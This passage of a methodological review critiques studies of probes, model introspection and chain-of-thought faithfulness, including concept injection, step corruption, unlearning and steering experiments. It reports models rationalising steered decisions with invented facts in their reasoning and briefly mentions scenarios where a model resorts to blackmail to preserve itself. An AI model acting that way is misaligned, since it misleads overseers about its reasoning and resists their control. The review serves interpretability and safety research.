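Validity is also a property of the text, not the model. A probe on the hidden states of another model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same trials, so someone who only wants to know whether the conclusions follow would do better to use Phi-3.5. Qwen's own hidden states matter for claims about what Qwen computed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to test whether a model has privileged knowledge about its own correctness. They trained classifiers to predict whether the model answers correctly, using hidden states either from that model or from other models that had read the same question. If the model has privileged knowledge, its own hidden states should predict better.

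### The shrinking advantage of the probe

The table shows the results of Villuri and colleagues for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
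| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (95% confidence interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The 8B model's written answers are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 8B answers contain neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem.

The probe's advantage over the margin falls from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. Some of this decline is a ceiling effect, since no score can exceed 1. The margin misranks 11.3% of pairs at 0.6B and only 2.0% at 8B. The probe corrects about two thirds of these errors at 0.6B and about 40% at 8B, so its relative advantage shrinks much less. However, the estimate for 8B is barely distinguishable from zero.

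A small overall gain can also hide many changes to individual verdicts. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 52 of these (63.4%). But the probe's total accuracy was 95.0%, which is only 22 more correct verdicts than the model's, so it must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. Replacing the model's answer with the probe's verdict whenever they disagree would therefore introduce some errors as well as correct others.

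The margin also helps explain why some prompts work better than others. Adding four worked examples to the 0.6B model's prompt moved its average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margins hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893), so the examples mainly corrected the cut-off. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above what the best cut-off could achieve, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed some computation.

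### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why a model's answers contain no information about the truth.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new cut-off, or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that relies on a linear readout |

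On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a smaller concealed part. The researchers then built a maze task in which implausible wording could not reveal the answer. An ant follows moves such as "3 units left, 2 units up", and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

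With paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. With 1,600 trials, the probe's score is unlikely to be luck, so the signal is probably weak, although the researchers call it absent. A more complex probe might also find something that a linear one missed.

On the maze task, with two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin captured 43% of the probe's lead over chance (0.087 of 0.204), compared with 83% on the logic task (0.387 of 0.464). The paper's main claim, that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores, fits the logic task better than the maze task, which has the cleaner controls. The difference may disappear as models get better at the task, since the margin of a 1.7B model reached 0.799 on mazes.

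The diagnoses don't cover every failure. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin scored 0.03 in one set-up, so it nearly always ranked the conclusions in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would give 0.97, which shows that the information was present, but no cut-off could correct the answers.

### When the answer itself reveals the error

The comparison so far depends on the model giving a one-word answer, but many claims about hidden knowledge are based on models that write freely. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on hidden states at the exact tokens of an answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods.

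Villuri and colleagues asked their models to write the conclusions themselves and then tried to predict which were correct. They compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the baseline scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two language models judged correctness strictly, the baseline scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. The baseline did well because the models often failed by writing fragments. Even for predictions made before the answer began, a baseline with four measures of difficulty beat every probe.

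Keyword labels depend on an answer's wording, which the hidden states also encode, so a probe trained on these labels can appear to detect correctness when it only detects certain words. Testing the probe on new problems doesn't reveal the mistake, because their labels have the same flaw.

These results don't refute Orgad and colleagues. When a model writes complete but false answers, the text contains fewer surface clues, and a probe might do better than the ten features. But without a surface baseline, a probe's success on freely written answers is not evidence that the model's internals contain information missing from its text.

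### Reasoning modes and reasoning operations

Two 2026 studies used probes to look for different kinds of reasoning inside a model and reached opposite conclusions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal modes for deduction (drawing a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They took 250 questions for each mode, all from a single benchmark. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the mode with 100% accuracy.

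Each mode came from only one benchmark, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark from its vocabulary or layout. For example, the abduction questions had two answer options and the others had four. The researchers therefore residualised the hidden states, subtracting whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

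That conclusion doesn't follow. The benchmark and mode labels are the same in this dataset, so the subtraction would have removed real modes as well. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1, 2 and 3 for three deduction questions and 7, 8 and 9 for three induction questions. The best prediction from the benchmark is its average, 2 or 8, which leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 for both groups. A linear probe can no longer separate the two groups, whether the original gap came from the layout or from a different way of reasoning.

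Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest subtracting only the number of options and the length. Conditional probing would not help either, because a baseline that includes the benchmark's name already predicts the mode perfectly, which leaves nothing for the hidden states to add. Neither the 100% nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence of whether the modes exist. To settle the question, researchers would need deductive, inductive and abductive questions written in the same format, on the same topics.

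The study's other evidence is also inconclusive. The researchers compared the text of each response with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time. They interpret this as a sign of a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred responses, a match rate nine points above chance is unlikely to be an accident, although it may reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. One of the format checks also looks faulty. The researchers report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the number of options, but labelling every two-option question as abduction and every four-option question as deduction would be right 66.7% of the time.

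*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoided confounding mode with benchmark by looking for different operations within the same CoT. GPT-5 labelled passages from solutions to mathematics and theorem problems with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. Its label matched the one most human annotators chose on 76% of a sample. The researchers then compared probes with classifiers that used only a passage's position in the CoT or only its words. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the operations.

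| Model | Position | Words | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Further controls support the result. The Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919 on passages that contained vocabulary typical of a different operation, and at least 0.916 among passages from similar positions in the CoT. The same word also had different hidden states depending on the operation around it, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

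This is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than word counts and position. But the word-based classifiers ignore word order, so they are a weak test of what can be inferred from the text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain enough information to determine them, and a capable language model could probably predict them from the text more accurately than the probe does. The study therefore shows that a model's hidden states reflect the function of what it is writing, but not that they reveal reasoning missing from the text. Jeong and colleagues do not present their labels as a record of hidden thought.

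*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request would require. It compared them with stronger baselines, which were classifiers based on word sequences or on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). The test included 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, and the classifiers about 62%.

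### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's report about its own state is evidence of access to that state only if an observer who had read the same text could not have produced the report. Answers to ordinary questions rarely meet this standard, because models have read many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by changing a model's activations (its internal numerical values) without changing its input. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector representing dust. Lindsey then added this vector to the activations while the model answered a different prompt, which said that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one and what it was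 about. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the concept. The report also had to come before the model first used the word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the concept from its own strange writing.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals made many false claims, so the success rate means little without the false-positive rate.

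Several controls address simpler explanations. Injecting a concept did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards saying yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims an injection just to have a reason to mention the word. The prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%. Random vectors worked less well, leading the model to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

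In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

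### The controls on self-reports

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't reveal (privileged access). It must also come from a representation of the model's own state as a state, which they call second-order computation. A thermostat responds to temperature without representing that it is doing so, and a model could likewise output "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value gets too large.

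Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel first re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A model read sentences about everyday behaviour, each with a label calculated from the model's own hidden states, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor its activations. But some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical behaviour, so a model could predict them by judging whether the behaviour was wrong. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new labels still depended on the hidden states but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and accuracy fell to nearly what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

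Other labels in the experiment came from the directions in which the hidden states varied most. Classifiers given only the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent the text before any layer processes it) predicted these labels at least as well as the model did. The same was true in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. The classifiers in that experiment needed only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The comparison is a little uneven, because the classifiers were trained on 450 examples and the models were given 30.

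These results show that success in the original experiments didn't require access to hidden states, but they don't rule out that the models have such access. An arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from a few hundred examples, so a model might fail on the shuffled labels even if it could read some of its internal states.

Lindsey's experiment is harder to explain away, because the input is the same with and without the injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that it meets the condition of privileged access, but they object that the model may detect only that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials without an injection in which the prompt included sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They used open-weight models because they couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. When Gemma-3-27B's only options were to report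 an injection or nothing, it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt.

They then let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and nothing. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer with one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
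|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel count this as a failure because, after an injection, the model chose the two kinds of interference about equally often. But it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its reports seem to contain some information about the type of interference. The results varied widely between concepts, however, and the model was near chance with the other wording.

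The model also did badly on the part of the task that needs no introspection. It reported a manipulated prompt in 27.7% of the trials that had one and in 22.3% of the trials that did not. A model that misses an instruction written in its prompt may not have understood the task, so its confusion about injections is weak evidence about introspection.

### Which claims about introspection survive

The controls undermine the claim that a model must be observing its own activations if it can predict labels calculated from them. They also undermine the claim that a model must be monitoring its own states if it can detect an injection, because a general sensitivity to anything unusual could produce the same reports. Lindsey defines introspective awareness as requiring the model to represent its state internally before describing it, but says that the experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

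The narrower causal finding still holds. Changing the activations of some Claude models changed what they reported about themselves, and sometimes the reports named the injected concept. The unusualness of the activations doesn't explain the correct names by itself, but a simpler mechanism might. The injected vector could trigger a general signal that something is unusual and separately make the model more likely to produce the concept's name.

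Evidence of privileged access also remains in studies that compared a model with an outside observer. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same information. A model could do this by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer, which requires access to its own computation but not a representation of that computation.

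*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that earlier studies of injected concepts lacked an independent observer, a second model that reads the same visible output and tries to name the concept. If the observer names the concept as well as the model being studied does, that model's report gives no information beyond what is already in the visible output.

A 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues has some of the strongest controls. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using randomly drawn weights for features of, say, a flat or a fridge. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. When asked in a new conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and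 −0.01), so general knowledge of people's preferences doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training had not covered.

Even these self-reports contain little that requires access to the model's internals. The researchers found which weights drove the model's choices by fitting a regression to many choices, and anyone who can query the model could do the same. The model's own report is useful mainly to someone who can't collect that many choices.

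## Intervening on the reasoning

Suppose a probe is better than any available reader of the text at ranking attempts at the same problem by how likely they are to fail. Neither difficulty nor wording can explain its success, but the model may still not use the information the probe detects. For example, a rushed attempt could leave a recognisable pattern in the hidden states and also end in a wrong answer. Erasing the pattern would then stop the probe from working without correcting the answer. To find out whether information contributes to an answer, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes.

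Researchers can intervene on the text, on the model's parameters or on its hidden states. Almost any disturbance changes some answers, so each test needs a comparison with a similar disturbance that lacks the feature being tested.

| Intervention | What a changed answer supports | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the CoT short | The missing text still mattered to the answer | A fresh start with the same total number of tokens, if the model continues after the cut |
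| Corrupting a step | The answer depends on what the step says | The same step reworded, with the rest of the text treated identically |
| Unlearning a step | The model draws on the step's content even when it writes nothing | Unlearning unrelated text equally strongly |
| Steering hidden states | The direction influences the answer | An equally large push in a random or unrelated direction |

### Cutting the text short

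Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the text interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 CoTs per question, averaging four sentences each. In the early-answering test, they cut each CoT after every sentence, asked the model to answer immediately, and counted how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full CoT. If further sentences no longer change the answer, they infer that the reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was fixed.

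The CoT changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On the easiest science test, the model scored 96% with or without a CoT, so the CoT had few answers to change. But a CoT can change many answers without improving accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, the CoT raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet its answers depended on the CoT more than those of any other test except AQuA.

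Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a chain of thought is faithful. They also point out that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model that settles on an answer early may go on to explain it accurately.

### What a partial text is worth

Other researchers cut the CoT at different points and let the model continue from each. A token limit can make continuations mostly fail from one point and mostly succeed from a slightly later one, even if the text in between contains no breakthrough, because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Suppose a problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve and each continuation is limited to 1,000. Continuations will fail from any point before token 2,000 and succeed from then on, even if the model makes steady progress and would solve the problem just as well in a fresh attempt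 of 3,000 tokens.

Bulut separates the two explanations with a restart control. If the cut comes after *t* tokens and the continuation may use *B* tokens, then

advantage = success rate of continuations − success rate of fresh starts with *t* + *B* tokens.

For example, if the reasoning is cut at 3,072 tokens and a continuation can use 1,024 more, a fresh start can use 4,096. If three of four continuations succeed and two of four fresh starts do, the advantage is 0.25.

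The experiment used the 89 problems and two small models from Bulut's early-signal test, giving 178 problem-model pairs. Each model wrote one long attempt per problem. Bulut cut each attempt at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and generated four continuations from each cut. A breakthrough required at least three of the four continuations to succeed at two consecutive cuts. To count as one that a restart could not achieve, it also needed an advantage of at least 0.5, and fresh starts with 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time.

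Only one of the 178 cells met all these conditions, with an advantage of 0.75 after 896 tokens. Bulut classed 84 of the cells as unsolved, and those could not have qualified, so one in 178 makes the result look rarer than it was. Among the rest, 43 reached the success threshold within 16 tokens, and in 37 a fresh start with 4,096 tokens also reached it.

Yet continuing beat restarting in all nine comparisons where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, with a median advantage of 0.31. These nine are among 13 Ministral-3 cells in which continuations reached the threshold only at the last cut. Both results can hold because a breakthrough must meet much stricter conditions than a win at equal length. An advantage of 0.31 falls short of the required 0.5, and there was no later cut to confirm these successes. A longer fresh start could also make up the difference, and the longest one tested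 reached the threshold in 11 of the 13 cells. Suppose that continuing succeeds 80% of the time with 5,000 tokens in total, while a fresh start succeeds 50% of the time with 5,000 and 80% with 8,000. The existing text then saves about 3,000 tokens, but the model could have solved the problem without it.

The nine wins probably overstate the saving. Bulut selected the cells because their continuations had succeeded, so lucky successes count in favour of continuing, but did not select the fresh starts by their results. The saving also depends on the model. On the later set of problems, excluding those solved almost at once, Ministral-3 solved 0% from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192. Gemma-4 solved between 10% and 12% across that range, so a higher limit did little to make up for whatever that model lacked.

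### Corrupting a step

To test whether the content of a step matters, Lanham and colleagues had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

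A changed answer like this is evidence that the text affects the answer. The text may still be an incomplete account of the reasoning, since a CoT can pass on the influence of a hint it never mentions. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Some answers will also change through random variation alone, because the model rewrites everything after the mistake. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, then letting the model continue, shows how many answers change this way. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test to look for information hidden in the phrasing, and accuracy stayed about the same.

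Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to locate the steps that matter most. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the change in the model's margin, the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any alternative:

effect = 100 × (original margin − corrupted margin) / |original margin|.

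If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50. The step with the largest average effect is what they call the reasoning horizon. They report that it lies 70–85% of the way through the CoT, and that later text has little or even a negative effect. Their detailed results are less uniform:

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
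|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logic with invented words | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so no later text could have lost its effect.

Another problem is that Ye and colleagues compare the full original CoT with one that has both a corrupted step and a missing ending, so either change could explain a large effect. Cutting the text at the same place with the correct step left in would separate the two. They acknowledge that a small effect may only mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient. Such a result is still useful to someone who wants to shorten CoTs, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the later steps when they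 are present.

The most surprising result is Gemma's on the logic task. The model was 99% accurate, and the average effect was −52.5, so it became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption. A model that ignored its CoT would have an effect near zero, so the text influences Gemma's confidence, though in the opposite direction to the one expected. Ye and colleagues instead conclude that Gemma's answer does not depend on its CoT.

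Another explanation for horizons near the end of a CoT, proposed in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), is that corruption studies find where the text states the final answer, which need not be where the model works it out. This could explain the two horizons at step 16, because the example CoT for that task ends by stating its conclusion. One test uses 500 word problems with CoTs whose steps are intact but whose ending gives a conflicting answer. The paper also says researchers should show that a model is more accurate with the CoT than without it before they claim that any position matters. Ye and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy without a CoT.

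Many of these studies test only questions that the model answered correctly, which can distort the result. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 50 questions and needs its CoT for another 50, of which it gets 25 right. It depends on the CoT for half of the questions, but for only a third of those it answers correctly (25 of 75). *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore keeps every CoT, including those that led to wrong answers. It compares the original task with two edited versions. One edit changes an intermediate value, and a program calculates the new correct answer. The other is a placebo that preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

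The test is much more informative when researchers can calculate how an edit should change the answer, because they can then check whether the model gives that answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this to tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. For instance, a grading rubric might award 2, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 3. If researchers change the 0 to a 2, a model that relies on the rubric should give a total of 5. A change to any other total would show that the edit affected the model, but not that the model followed the rubric.

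### Unlearning a step

When a fact is deleted from the text, the model may recall it from its parameters and give the same answer. To address this, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, designed FUR, the unlearning test that Zaman and Srivastava later used. If unlearning a step changes the answer the model gives without a CoT, they infer that the knowledge in the step had been contributing to that answer. This inference is about what the model knows, so a positive result does not show that writing the step down made any difference.

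The researchers used three controls to check the unlearning. The step has to become less likely, the answers to 20 other questions from the same test should stay the same, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test should stay about the same. For Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, the probability of the step fell by 43%, 98.3% of the other answers stayed the same, and the knowledge score went from 63.9 to 63.8. Unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of the CoTs, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it for 16.2%.

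General damage can't easily account for that 39.6%. The CoTs had about five steps each, so the test had about five chances to change each answer. If each round of unlearning changes 1.7% of answers at random, five rounds will change about 8% (1 − 0.983⁵). For Mistral on sports questions, though, 5.2% of the other answers changed per step. The same calculation gives 23%, about half of the 45% that the test counted as faithful.

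Even this underestimates the possible damage, because the 20 other questions are usually about different things. Training a model to avoid a sentence about magnets might disturb its answer to a question about magnets whether or not it had used that sentence. None of the three controls tests for this. In a matched control, the model would unlearn an irrelevant fact, or the words of the step in shuffled order, until their probability had fallen as far as the step's did. If that changed nearly as many answers, most of the score would come from the training rather than the step's meaning.

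Tutek and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly they unlearned the steps and how often the answer changed, which they take as a sign that the CoTs are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning would also do more damage to the model, so the correlation does not distinguish faithfulness from damage. They report that the new CoTs supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, but such a result was likely, since they had selected cases in which the model's answer after its CoT had changed. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the test's results (0.15), so the test may not identify a step that looks essential to a reader.

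### Signals that predict and signals that act

Steering tests whether a direction in the hidden states influences what the model does. Researchers add or subtract a vector while the model runs and compare its behaviour with and without the change.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, or 0.79 using only the hidden state from the first step. A classifier based on the words of the first step reached only 0.59. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). After trying four ways to use the probe's signal to improve answers, they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

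Two of the four experiments are not causal tests. In one, the researchers picked the attempt with the lowest predicted chance of error, which does not change any attempt. In the other, they asked the model to revise answers that the probe had flagged, which tests whether the model can correct itself when prompted.

The other two do change the hidden states. For steering, the researchers multiplied the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction by 1 − α. A value of α = 1 removes that part, and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Removing it raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by six points in the 3B model but raised it by four in the 7B model. In a further test, they used problems that the model sometimes solves and transplanted hidden states from correct attempts into new ones:

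| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with those from a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blend the two equally | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction (α = 0.5) | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction (α = 2) | 61% | 47% |

The collapse to 0% doesn't show that the signal is not causal, though Yuan and colleagues regard it as their strongest evidence. The blended states made the output incoherent, and a model that can no longer write sensibly will fail whatever role the error signal played. They also report no comparison with a random direction. Subtracting the error direction from the 7B model raised its accuracy from 33% to 47%, contrary to what their conclusion predicts. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which the increase would be from five correct answers to seven,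 so this isn't good evidence for a causal role either.

Accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. If an error signal controlled when the model double-checked its work, removing the signal would reduce the checking without correcting the answers. The experiments therefore show that these edits did not reliably repair the reasoning, but they do not rule out that the signal has some effect.

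A null result is more convincing if the researchers show that the intervention reached its target. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) used a probe that predicts from a problem's text how many tokens a model will write. In a pre-registered test on 60 problems, they pushed the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B along the probe's direction at one layer. The probe's predictions from later layers moved as intended, by about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale (roughly 20% in tokens, if the logarithm is natural), but the length of the model's reasoning did not change. Ishraq and colleagues limit the result to one layer, one strength and one model, and note that difficulty is spread over 20 to 50 directions, so a push along all of them might still have an effect.

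### Steering an early decision

Some early signals do influence what follows. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model has already decided, before it starts to reason, if it will call a tool such as a weather service. Probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. This result alone is unsurprising, because the prompt lists the available tools and often determines whether any of them fits the request.

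For the causal test, they averaged the hidden states at that point separately for cases where the model called a tool and cases where it did not, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect is specific to the vector's direction and not a general result of disturbing the model.

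The CoT usually changed to fit the new decision. In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it has no way to play music. With steering, it convinces itself in the CoT that the volume control is the right tool, and sets the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, Qwen3-4B invented facts or intentions in its CoT to support the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

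The researchers conclude that models can encode a decision before they deliberate and then rationalise it. Steering shows that this direction affects decisions, but not that the early state determines them. The researchers applied the vector throughout the response, so it may have influenced each sentence of the CoT directly. Adding the vector only at the end of the prompt would test the effect of the early state.

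Their own comparison suggests that the reasoning plays a part. The table shows the share of decisions that the strongest steering reversed in Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off.

| Benchmark and direction | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, against calling a tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards calling a tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, against calling a tool | 26% | 20% |
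| BFCL, towards calling a tool | 53% | 27% |

If the CoT only justified a decision the model had already made, steering should work about equally well without it. The higher rates with reasoning could mean that the model follows arguments it wrote under the vector's influence, or that a longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on. A CoT can therefore rationalise the effect of steering and still help to produce the final decision.

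### When actions do not follow decodable beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for cases where a model has the information it needs but acts against it. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes to read the model's position and the state of the key and door. They call the probes' output probabilities the model's beliefs, and used the model's moves to estimate how much it values each position.

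The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model loses by not taking the best move under the beliefs that the probes decode. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.8. Moving right is worth 0.2 from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 0.36. If the model moves right, the gap is 0.44. The average gap over 3,194 moves was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the probes decoded its position less accurately after reasoning.

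This gap depends on the estimated values, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect errors in the estimates rather than the model's failure to act on its beliefs. Direct questioning gives simpler evidence, but only in three illustrative cases, where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved into it.

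The interventions are more informative. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different situation, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that fitted the substituted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move that fitted its actual situation. They also tried adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model then changed its preferred move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The model clearly responds to the text, but the added sentence states a conclusion, so this second test doesn't show whether the model uses the reasoning steps before it.

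Changing the hidden states was much less effective. The team chose 12 consecutive tokens where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Steering the hidden states at these tokens towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing them all with the states from another situation produced that situation's move in 20.8% of cases, so they do contain something that affects the action. Okcu and colleagues accept that the model may still use the decoded information. The probe did not measure which move the model preferred, so these tokens may have been a poor place to steer its choice.

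### Unnatural text, spare routes and general damage

A common objection to text edits is that the model would never have written the edited text. It may react to the oddity of an abrupt mistake or inserted sentence rather than to the content. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid this by resampling. They let the model continue many times from the same point, select a continuation with the property they want to study, and see what follows. On decision-making tasks, edits the model had not written itself had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. *Thought Branches* also covers scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail and sometimes writes that it wants to preserve itself. Those sentences had little causal effect on the decision, so quoting one as the motive would be misleading.

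Resampling addresses the objection for any sentence the model sometimes writes. It can't test sentences the model never produces, and the selected sentences may differ from the others in ways besides the property being studied. If someone other than the model has to write the edit, the best available comparison is a placebo edit by the same writer.

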